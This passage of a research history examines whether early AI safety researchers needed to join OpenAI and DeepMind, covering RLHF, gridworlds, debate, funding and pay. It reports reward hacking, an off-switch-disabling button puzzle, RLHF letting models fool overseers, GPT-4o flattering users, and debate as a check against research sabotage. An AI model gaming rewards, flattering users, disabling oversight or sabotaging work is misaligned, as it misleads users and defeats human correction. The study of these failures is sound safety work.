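The claim that the field needed Christiano in particular is harder to judge, because other people might soon have done the same experiments. In the same interview he called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method he helped to develop, "a very early and natural step", and said that researchers in robotics and elsewhere had already worked on learning goals from people. Amodei and Leike also worked on the first paper, and they might have managed without him, perhaps more slowly, while he worked on theory. Anyone who shared MIRI's view of which research mattered would count his four years away from theory as a loss.

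Christiano was looking back after six years, and people tend to remember their careers as more planned than they were. But he had said something similar much earlier. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session at the end of April 2021, he wrote that he had "generally expected to transition back to this work eventually", meaning conceptual and theoretical research. That makes it less likely that he invented the plan afterwards, although he had already left OpenAI a few months before. When he described his job in 2018, he talked about writing code, running experiments and working out what capabilities people would need in order to build aligned AI in five, ten or twenty years. This fits his later account but doesn't mention a plan to return to theory.

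He also did not explain why empirical work had to begin at OpenAI. He told TIME only that he could help to start it there, and did not say whether he had considered founding an organisation for it instead.

### Did any of them consider founding a nonprofit?

None of the five says that they considered or ruled out founding a nonprofit before they took a job at a lab. Their jobs at labs are on record, but it is an inference that they took them instead of founding something.

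The nearest thing to a discussion of the choice is another of Christiano's answers from 2018. His interviewer asked how the field should divide extra resources between existing research organisations and new projects, given that new ones might splinter the effort. Christiano said he would rather not see many more organisations developing AI, because it is harder for many developers to reach agreements about safety. For projects that only did alignment research, he did not think it mattered much, and other considerations should decide. He was speaking about the field in general and did not say whether he had ever thought of starting an alignment organisation himself. By September 2019 he was on the board of a new one, Ought, according to Bergal.

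The others' silence about founding anything is weak evidence of what they intended, because the interviews were mostly about how to get a job like theirs.

The earliest recruits to OpenAI did not clearly have to choose between joining a lab and building a new nonprofit, because OpenAI was itself a new nonprofit. Olsson, who joined in 2016, recalls that it was very small and still taking shape, and that she was excited about "jumping in on the ground floor". Unlike people who joined DeepMind, someone who joined OpenAI then could reasonably have thought they were helping to build a new organisation devoted to beneficial AI.

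Brundage discussed founding a nonprofit only when he left OpenAI in 2024, at least five years after he joined. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he wrote that he would start a nonprofit, join an existing one, or both, to work on AI policy research and advocacy. He wanted more independence, more freedom to publish, and more time for issues that affect the whole AI industry.

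## What research did the lab teams do, and did it need a lab?

A small nonprofit with good engineers could have afforded most of the research that the safety teams published between 2017 and 2020. The early work used video games and simulated robots, and ran on equipment that anyone could rent. The main exception came at the end of this period, when OpenAI's team trained versions of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI kept private, to write better summaries.

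### Learning a reward from people's choices

For many tasks nobody can write a good reward, as the CoastRunners boat showed. A person could score an agent's behaviour instead, but agents practise for hundreds or thousands of hours, which is far more than anyone can watch. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge less than 1% of the behaviour and trained a neural network, the reward model, to judge the rest. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It runs in a loop:

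1. The agent acts in a game or simulation, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. The person can also call a tie or skip the pair.
3. The software refits the reward model to the choices collected so far.
4. The agent trains on the updated rewards. Its behaviour changes, which gives the person new clips to compare.

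Fitting the reward model takes a rule that turns rewards into a prediction about people. The model gives every moment of a clip a number. Call the sum of those numbers R1 for the first clip and R2 for the second. The predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is then

P = e<sup>R1</sup> / (e<sup>R1</sup> + e<sup>R2</sup>)

Suppose the sums are 2 and 1. Since e<sup>2</sup> is about 7.39 and e is about 2.72, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the gap between the sums matters, so 12 and 11 would also give 73%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, because the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

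Each choice then corrects the model. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, in which case the fitting lowers the first clip's rewards and raises the second's. Because people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the 73% to about 71%.

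They first tried the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents that could see the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal on most, but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because the short clips of it are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard algorithm. An untrained agent rarely overtakes a car by luck, and the raters rewarded it for getting close. Each result with human feedback came from a single run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

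The method was ultimately meant to teach behaviour for which no reward function existed. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. The researchers made these comparisons themselves, but hired contractors for most of the other tasks.

People had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the reward model learned only from clips gathered at the start, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced endless rallies. The early clips showed only poor play, so the reward model learned only part of what people wanted, and the agent maximized that part. This was reward hacking again, with a learned reward instead of a written one. Continued feedback corrects the problem only while people can tell good behaviour from bad.

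None of this was expensive. Training an Atari agent took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor (GPU) and cost about $25. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, or $36 of labour at the American minimum wage. Including labour, 300 such runs would have cost less than $20,000, which is less than 1% of the $2.3 million MIRI raised in 2016.

The project did need people who could make deep reinforcement learning work. It also benefited from Christiano's boss, Amodei. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that he considered using simulated feedback, but Amodei persuaded him that using real people would make a more compelling demonstration. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to, and many in alignment, thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical. A paper from OpenAI and DeepMind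 probably had a better chance of changing their minds than the same paper from an unknown nonprofit.

### Toy worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), published by DeepMind's team that same year, needed even fewer resources. It turned eight safety problems into puzzles on grids of at most ten cells by ten. The agent moves one cell at a time, loses a point for each step and usually gains 50 for reaching a goal. It sees this reward but never sees a second score, which measures how well it did what the designers really wanted.

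In one puzzle, a box blocks the short route to the goal. An agent that takes this route pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways, so it can still be moved back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the short route earns 45 points of visible reward but only 35 on the hidden score, which deducts 10 for the trapped box, while the longer route earns 43 on both. An agent that maximizes only the visible reward will therefore trap the box. Another puzzle has a tile that freezes the agent half the time, as an off switch might, and a button that disables the tile. The designers wanted the agent to leave the button alone.

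Leike and colleagues tested two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score wherever it differed from the reward. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that this was unsurprising, because neither agent had a way to handle the difference. Their main contribution was to state vague worries precisely enough for other people to test solutions. They left out two of the biggest topics, scalable oversight and interpretability, because these were hard to express on a grid.

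A couple of doctoral students could have built the gridworlds, which needed no special hardware. DeepMind gave the code away, and people still use the gridworlds nine years later to test systems that did not exist in 2017. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives language models a text version of the grid and a list of possible moves. It does not describe the goal or what counts as safe, partly because nobody can write down every safe action in advance.

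### Judging what people cannot check

RLHF depends on people being able to tell which of two results is better. OpenAI's team expected that people would be unable to do this on hard tasks, and in 2018 it published two proposals, debate and amplification, for extending human judgement.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, who rewards the one that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the paper's example, two systems called Alice and Bob are asked where someone should go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to know either fact in advance,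 because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever hurts the other's case.

Their theoretical argument shows how a weak judge could settle a very large question. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge cannot count them, but Alice must also state how many lie in each half of the range, and if her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check. Because Bob can expose a false total this way, Alice does best to tell the truth from the start.

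Irving and his co-authors generalised this using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can only check a finished answer can handle problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. A judge who watches a perfectly played debate can handle problems in PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. Most researchers think PSPACE is much larger than NP. But the proof assumes perfect debaters and a judge who follows the rules exactly, and they worried that human judges might side with what they already believed.

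The experiment was tiny by comparison. The judge was a small neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image, one honest and one dishonest, each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels. The judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The researchers also built a website where people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The honest side usually won, but the games were informal and the researchers reported no figures.

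These results provide little evidence about arguments in ordinary language, where a debater can mislead without saying anything false. The experiments also did not need a lab, because the judge's design came from a public software tutorial and the debaters used a search algorithm that required no training.

In the second proposal, amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI system. The system then learns to give the answer that the person and the copies reached together. This makes the copies a little better, so the group can answer a slightly harder question.

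*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested amplification on five mathematical puzzles. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the system has to find which item it reaches after a number of steps, such as 40. It can look up single steps. For 40 steps, it splits the question in two, finding where the first 20 steps lead and then where another 20 lead from there. It learns to answer questions about short sequences first, then uses those answers to learn longer ones.

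A simple program, rather than a person, split up the questions. It answered between 6,000 and 24,000 requests per puzzle, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification learned almost as fast as ordinary training but used about twice as much computing per question. According to the paper, the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

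The nonprofit Ought, whose board Christiano joined, was already studying how a person could break a difficult task into pieces small enough to solve in a manageable time. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as closely related to this 2018 project, called "factored cognition". So in 2018 a lab and an independent organisation were working on related parts of the same problem, and the independent organisation was studying the part that involved people.

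Working at a lab should have become an advantage once language models could take part in real debates, but OpenAI's models remained too weak for this research for longer than Christiano expected. In the discussion under his 2023 post, he wrote that he had thought debate and similar methods would start to work on models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

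Debate is still unproven. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) pointed out that under the 2018 rules, the honest debater might need an impossible amount of computing to defend a true answer. It introduced new rules that let the honest debater win with a feasible amount, even against a dishonest one with far more. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out what a company would have to show before it could rely on debate to stop an AI that does research from sabotaging that work. The company would have to show that the system debates well, that good debaters are mostly honest, that this one will stay honest in use, and that occasional errors will do no great harm. The paper also lists research problems that must be solved before the argument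 is convincing.

### Language models

Christiano recalls in the 2023 post that OpenAI's team prototyped RLHF on an older kind of language model in mid-2017, but the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. In 2018, Irving built a larger team, which had to write much of its own infrastructure because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time.

The first results were mixed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons to train a model to continue a text in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. Summarisation took 60,000 comparisons, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the original text. The paid labellers liked these summaries, possibly because they judged them by simple rules of thumb. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story about another OpenAI model,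 which was rewarded for positive sentiment and ended up writing about wedding parties whatever the prompt.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues got much better results in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained labellers carefully, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They then used RLHF on two GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the smaller model's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written. For a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. For the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, it was about 65%, even after a correction for its longer summaries.

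To keep the model from exploiting the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues made it pay for straying from its original behaviour:

total reward = reward model's score − β × log(p<sub>new</sub> / p<sub>old</sub>)

Here p<sub>new</sub> is the probability that the trained model would write this summary, p<sub>old</sub> is the probability that the original would have written it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes a summary 100 times as likely, the penalty is about 4.6β, since the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. The penalty was necessary because when the researchers weakened it, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until a high score from the reward model predicted that people would dislike the summary.

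The final stage of training the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, which would have cost about $23,000 at an assumed $3 an hour per GPU. Labelling took thousands of hours, and 5,000 hours at $15 an hour would have cost $75,000. Nine people wrote the paper, and employing even five of them full time for a year would have cost far more, $1.5 million at the $300,000 a year that Farquhar assumed for an industry researcher. That would have been a large expense for a nonprofit of MIRI's size, but an affordable one.

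To use GPT-3, a nonprofit would have had to reproduce OpenAI's work or persuade OpenAI to share the model. Stiennon and colleagues thank four people for training and evaluating the original models, and many more for the computing systems that supported them. A nonprofit could instead have used the weaker GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in full in November 2019. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, slightly more than the smaller of the two summarisers, though it was trained on much less text. An outside team with enough engineers could have tried a similar experiment on it within months of OpenAI's.

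OpenAI's interpretability research depended much less on the company's own models. In March 2020 Olah and his colleagues began a series of articles called Circuits, mostly about InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google had trained years before and anyone could download. They found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle, and traced how the network combines simpler parts into more complex ones, such as windows and wheels into a car. The work required patience and good visualisation tools but no labellers or secret models, so a nonprofit could have done it if it had been able to hire Olah.

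### Did RLHF speed up AI development?

The main objection to this research is that RLHF made language models better products and so brought dangerous AI closer. According to Christiano's 2023 post, his team polished the summarisation method until it seemed ready for production. Some team members then began applying the method to OpenAI's products, and their project grew into a separate team. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF.

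Christiano wrote the post two months later to defend his work. He argued that RLHF had mattered little to OpenAI's income so far, because training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more useful. He also thought holding it back would have been unwise, because people would have underestimated what AI systems could do, and progress would have come later and more suddenly. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by "a few days".

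The sharpest critic in the comments, whom Christiano calls Oliver, found this baffling. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He also doubted that others would have set up RLHF soon. The only other lab building advanced AI that he knew had done so was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

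Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. The best available test was to compare OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had learned to imitate highly rated answers, with its text-davinci-003, which had been through RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement, which supports him, but not strongly. Other commenters noted that OpenAI may have changed more than the training method between the two. Oliver later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that he considered it unsellable. He believed it had not been through RLHF, but he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

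Oliver and Christiano were closer than they had sounded once they put numbers on the effect. Oliver estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Oliver estimated eight to sixteen weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which makes RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Both men were guessing, and another commenter thought the investment figures were far too high. Oliver's larger worry, which the delay estimates don't measure, was that more companies would join the race and that governments would find it harder to regulate them.

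Christiano's claim that RLHF was inevitable also causes him a problem. If others would soon have developed it, his team's work brought forward the benefits for safety by no more than it brought forward the harm. He answered that doing something sooner matters a great deal in science. That is fair, but researchers have to make use of the extra time. Christiano had wanted RLHF mainly as a foundation for debate and amplification, and he conceded that most of the follow-up work did not do well on GPT-3 and seemed to start working only on later models. He wrote that safety researchers could have worked on methods that suit smaller models while they waited for someone else to develop RLHF, and he called this the most compelling argument that the work did not have much impact. On the evidence he gives, RLHF probably helped safety research before 2021 somewhat less than he had hoped, and it probably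 contributed somewhat more to OpenAI's products than he first allowed.

Other critics said that RLHF hides problems, because it teaches a model to avoid whatever looks bad to people, even when it isn't bad, and doesn't correct what looks fine but isn't. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic cases of a model fooling its overseers. A milder case has since appeared in ordinary use. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The company partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Eight years of improvements to RLHF had not solved its original problem, which is that people's approval is only a proxy for what is good for them.

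Christiano thought the critics were objecting to the wrong work. He wrote that the better case against safety researchers at labs was that they had helped to train the language models themselves. Amodei, Ziegler and Askell all co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. Working at a nonprofit would have kept them off that project, though OpenAI might well have found others to do the same work.

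## How did funders, pay and career advice favour the labs?

A nonprofit could have afforded most of the labs' early safety research, but it would have needed a donor and trained researchers willing to work there, both of which the labs found more easily.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which already funded MIRI, FHI and CHAI, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead and gave the money as general support, so OpenAI could choose how to spend it.

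Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for its grant to OpenAI "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It thought the money alone would probably do some good, but it mainly wanted a close relationship with a group that employed top researchers, was advancing the state of the art, and was trying to build transformative AI, which could change society as much as the industrial revolution. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. DeepMind belonged to Google and hardly needed donations, so OpenAI was probably the only one of the two where a grant could come with a board seat.

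Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research, to the extent there was promising work to do, and for serious study of future policy problems.

Open Philanthropy knew that the size of the grant would surprise people and gave several reasons for it. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence on the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought that the world more than ten years ahead was too hard to predict for it to bet on one line of research, and it expected a relationship with OpenAI to be useful in many possible futures. Finally, it disliked providing too much of any organisation's budget, and OpenAI, unlike most safety groups, had other large donors.

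That last reason is sensible for a foundation, but it disadvantages new nonprofits, which often start with one main donor. The argument from influence also disadvantages them, because a new organisation that only did alignment research could not offer Open Philanthropy a say in how a leading lab behaved, however good its research was.

Open Philanthropy expected leading AI companies to be essential for creating good places to do technical safety research, especially if industry became more important relative to universities. It also hoped the partnership would make safety work more respectable and improve the career options of leading people who wanted to do it. It did not say that it wanted researchers to choose labs over nonprofits.

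### The people behind the decision

Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also its own technical advisers. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. (The disclosure also shows that Christiano was at OpenAI by March 2017, a few months earlier than Amodei's interview establishes.)

These ties matter because Open Philanthropy had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely on the views of its technical advisers. It did not say which advisers, and it had also talked to other AI labs and safety organisations. But at least two of its advisers worked for OpenAI, which received the money.

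In April 2017 the blogger Ben Hoffman attacked the grant in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. Sarah Constantin commented on his post that the grant looked like nepotism from the outside. She thought an impersonal test should decide where the money went, such as a comparison of all the organisations and researchers working on AI safety, and complained that Open Philanthropy had published nothing of the kind. She did not object to people in a small field knowing each other, or to a funder hearing about an opportunity from friends. She and another commenter also pointed out that the funder's shortlist left out two serious players, Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory.

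Constantin was right that disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. But the decision can be explained without the friendships, because a funder that expected AI to arrive soon and wanted a seat at a leading lab had very few labs to choose from.

### How large was it?

The yearly payment of $10 million was about one and a half times the $6.56 million that Farquhar estimated for the whole AI safety field in 2016. In February 2017, a month before the grant, he forecast in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* that the field would spend $10.5 million that year, only slightly more than this one donor was about to give one lab.

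The comparison overstates how much the grant funded safety work. Open Philanthropy itself said that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI. In July 2017, two of OpenAI's roughly 55 staff were on its safety team. If the $10 million had been divided equally among all staff, those two people's combined share would have been less than $400,000. The comparison does show how much a donor worried about AI risk would pay for influence over a lab.

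It was a large sum for OpenAI as well. The founders had announced commitments of $1 billion, but the tax filings in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show contributions of only about $130 million from 2016 to 2019. Open Philanthropy's $30 million would have been about a quarter of the roughly $117 million OpenAI received from 2017 to 2019, the years the grant was meant to cover.

MIRI got much less. Open Philanthropy gave it $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research agenda. Open Philanthropy was not convinced that MIRI's approach was worth more than others, and it had trouble judging the technical quality of the work. It also worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended, because it had made few other grants in the field.

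Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy raised its support for MIRI to $3.75 million over three years, mainly because of a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's main result of 2016. The reviewer was an outstanding machine learning researcher interested in safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after considering its advisers' views together, but it now thought MIRI's research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable, partly because the research was so different from everything else in the field.

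Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $1.25 million a year, one eighth of what it gave OpenAI. Relative to its size, though, MIRI received more, as Open Philanthropy was aiming to cover about half of its budget.

Open Philanthropy also judged the two grants by different standards. MIRI had to convince a sceptical funder that its research was good, while OpenAI had to be important, and its safety research had barely begun. A new nonprofit for empirical alignment research in 2017 would not have been important enough to qualify as OpenAI did, and it would have had no results to show that its research was good. It might still have found money, since Open Philanthropy, or at least its advisers, preferred the empirical approach to MIRI's. None of the grants described here shows that Open Philanthropy rejected such a proposal.

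### What the labs paid

American nonprofits have to report the pay of their officers and best-paid employees, so some of OpenAI's early salaries are public. For MIRI, Civic Intelligence's *NATE SOARES* and *ELIEZER YUDKOWSKY* add up the pay reported for each man in tax filings. The site matches people by name only, which could mix up namesakes, though neither name is common. Both men's pay was much higher in 2023 and 2024, so the table averages only the earlier filings, which seem to begin in 2014 or 2015.

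| Person | Employer | Period | Pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | 2016 | $1,900,000 |
| Ian Goodfellow | OpenAI | 2016, from March | $808,000 |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | 2018 | $384,000 |
| Chris Olah | OpenAI | 2019 | $420,000 |
| Amanda Askell | OpenAI | 2020 | $190,000 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | average to 2022 | about $138,000 |
| Nate Soares | MIRI | average to 2022 | about $107,000 |

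The two largest figures are misleading as a guide to safety researchers' pay, because they include signing bonuses and neither man worked on the safety team. Sutskever's pay had fallen to $175,000 by 2018. Olah's figure includes $133,000 from a related organisation. The filings don't list Christiano or show what a junior engineer such as Ziegler earned.

Amodei earned roughly three times as much as the people who ran MIRI. That gap is large, but far smaller than the tenfold rise in cost that Farquhar gives for a researcher moving from a nonprofit to OpenAI. He puts the cost of an industry researcher at $300,000, including overheads, which implies about $30,000 for the nonprofit researcher. That could fit someone living on a small grant, but not a researcher at MIRI, whose 2016 budget of $1.75 million comes to $250,000 for each of its seven research fellows when all other costs are included.

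His figure for industry was probably too low for OpenAI, which spent $28.7 million in 2017, or more than $500,000 for each of its roughly 55 staff.

Other employers paid more than OpenAI. Cade Metz of the New York Times reported that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock at large technology companies. As a nonprofit, OpenAI could not offer stock options. Sutskever said that he and others had turned down offers worth several times what OpenAI paid them (Metz, 2018, *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*). Amodei and Olah may well have given up money when they left Google. Goodfellow went back to Google after 11 months, and Andrej Karpathy, another early OpenAI researcher, left for Tesla.

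Pay therefore does little to explain why anyone chose OpenAI over Google, but it better explains why a small nonprofit would have struggled to build a machine learning team. Even five beginners at the bottom of Metz's range would have taken up most of MIRI's 2016 budget. A nonprofit could have hoped that idealists would accept less, as some did at OpenAI. But although OpenAI was offering them less than Google paid, it still had more than $7 million for salaries and benefits in its first year.

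A nonprofit could pay these salaries if it had enough funding. OpenAI was a nonprofit, and it could pay them because its donors gave it tens of millions of dollars. An independent alignment organisation with similar donors could have done the same.

### Was the field short of people or of money?

In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published in March 2018, Wiblin asked Jan Leike whether people with high earning power should take well-paid jobs and donate to AI safety. Leike answered that technical AI safety had a talent gap "so much larger than the funding gap" that he wouldn't worry about putting in more money. He said the worst shortage was of people with doctorates in machine learning, which he thought was much more severe than the shortage of logicians for MIRI's kind of research.

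Other evidence also suggests a shortage of people. Russell and MIRI had given up a funded project because they could not fill one postdoctoral post in time. Farquhar suggested that slow hiring at the new university centres might hold back the field's spending in 2017.

But Leike worked at DeepMind, which Google funded. Its safety team could not find enough qualified people who cared about safety, and more donations would not have helped it. Groups that relied on grants were in a different position. Farquhar warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when the grants that supported FHI and many university researchers would run out.

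The shortages of talent and money were also connected. Leike said that anyone with a machine learning doctorate could easily find a comfortable, very well-paid job. Organisations need money to compete for such people, so a poor employer can see a funding gap where a rich one sees a talent gap. More money could have changed where experienced researchers worked, though it would not have quickly increased their number. In a field with a few dozen people, such moves would have made a difference.

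### Career advice

80,000 Hours treated lab jobs as the goal of a career in technical safety, most clearly in its interview with Leike. The introduction turns his career into a set of steps: study computer science and mathematics, publish a paper, get a doctorate, meet future colleagues at the big conferences and "finally, get yourself hired". When Wiblin asked where someone might work before they were ready to apply to DeepMind, Leike suggested internships, start-ups and a postdoctoral job in industry.

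The accompanying notes linked to jobs at DeepMind and OpenAI but not at MIRI. MIRI came up near the end, when Wiblin asked whether there were technical approaches other than machine learning. Leike said there were, and that a doctorate in logic was probably the right background for MIRI's.

Other episodes were more balanced. In the one with Ziegler and Olsson later in 2018, engineers heard that MIRI was hiring. Farquhar had urged the effective altruism movement to "go out of its way" to help the new university centres recruit, so effective altruists did not all favour the labs.

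The advice cannot explain the earliest moves, because Amodei, Leike, Christiano and Krakovna had all joined a lab before 80,000 Hours interviewed Amodei in July 2017. It could have influenced Barnes, Ngo and Shah, who joined later, but this report has no statement from any of them that it did. Its effect on most listeners is also hard to separate from that of the job market, because in 2018 most open jobs training neural networks to be safe were at the two labs.

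80,000 Hours has since become more cautious. In 2023 its guide to working at leading AI labs said that "many roles" there had a high potential for reducing risk. After rewriting the guide the next year, 80,000 Hours and Koehler (2024) explained in a forum post that recent events had made them more concerned about people working for frontier AI companies. The current version, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), has been updated to include events from 2025. It says "some roles", and its overall recommendation is "it's complicated".

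It still rates some safety, governance and security jobs at the labs among the most valuable anywhere, because staff there may have stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators. It advises readers to avoid most other jobs at these companies unless they really trust the leadership, since those jobs mainly help build powerful AI sooner. It also rejects the common excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. A company usually hires the person it expects to do the job best, so the runner-up would probably do less of the harmful work.

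The guide says a lab job can make people less independent. High pay that grows with time makes it hard to leave, and colleagues may gradually talk a new employee out of justified worries. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial pressure to get departing staff to promise not to criticise it. The guide singles out OpenAI for other reasons too, including reports that it never gave one of its safety teams the computing power it had publicly promised.

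The guide also says there are many more good options outside the companies than there used to be. It lists nonprofits such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, as well as government institutes and university groups.

Lab jobs nevertheless remain prominent. In 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board listed 95 openings at the three big labs: 39 at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It included only their safety, policy and security jobs. FAR AI, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, three of the larger independent research groups, had 33 openings between them.

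In July 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The reason given in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) is that the board's manager now considers it quite plausible that transformative AI will arrive within five years. The change pushes experienced people harder towards AI, but 80,000 Hours did not say in the announcement whether they should prefer a lab or a nonprofit.

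The career advice and the grants are no longer independent of each other, and may never have been. 80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, the current name of Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded. That doesn't show that the funder told 80,000 Hours what to recommend, and the 80,000 Hours guide is now quite critical of OpenAI. But someone who consulted both organisations would get less varied opinions than they might expect.

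### Hoffman's objection

Hoffman argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research was on the path to superintelligence. If it was, a second strong lab would make a race with DeepMind more likely, and publishing the results would help less careful developers. If it wasn't, which he thought more likely, OpenAI would take money, attention and talent from groups such as MIRI and FHI that were working on the real problem.

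Hoffman wrote that the grant to OpenAI was Open Philanthropy's largest ever, and bigger than its recent grants to MIRI, FHI, the Future of Life Institute and CHAI combined. He added that it would take up much of the time Karnofsky had for AI safety. Hoffman also expected OpenAI to dominate the public image of AI safety, which would make it hard for newcomers to find the groups working directly on long-term alignment.

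Constantin also feared the grant would spread the idea that AI safety is basically machine learning, and that people could move between safety work and ordinary industry jobs without hurting their careers. She wrote that ambitious people would want to believe this, but she thought the hard part of the problem would require entirely new mathematics or computer science. Leike expressed much the same idea she feared when he told Wiblin that AI and AI safety were not two different things, and that a trained machine learning researcher already had all the necessary skills. He may not have got this view from the grant, since Amodei and his co-authors had presented safety in much the same way in 2016.

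Christiano replied to Hoffman in the comments, speaking only for himself. He agreed that OpenAI was not yet investing much in alignment. But he thought researchers should try to align machine learning systems, and he complained that Hoffman had not engaged with his argument for this. He gave his own approach about an even chance of working, and said MIRI's view was that it would "obviously not" work. He thought people should try the easy approaches thoroughly before rallying everyone behind a very hard one.

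Hoffman admitted that he owed Christiano an answer on this. He thought it more likely than not that MIRI was right, and that AGI would need a different kind of safety research. Much of the dispute about talent depends on this disagreement. A researcher who joined OpenAI instead of MIRI was a loss to the field if MIRI was right, and probably a gain if Christiano was. Neither view settles whether an independent organisation doing Christiano's kind of work would have been better still.

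Two of the reasons Open Philanthropy published for the grant also answer Hoffman, though it did not write them as a reply. It argued that influence at the labs was worth having if they were going to decide how AI turned out, and that a lab's interest would make safety research more respectable everywhere. One commenter made the second point more bluntly, saying that researchers had often ignored MIRI but would listen to Google or Facebook. Hoffman replied that using the right words was not enough, because some of those researchers would have to do actual safety research.

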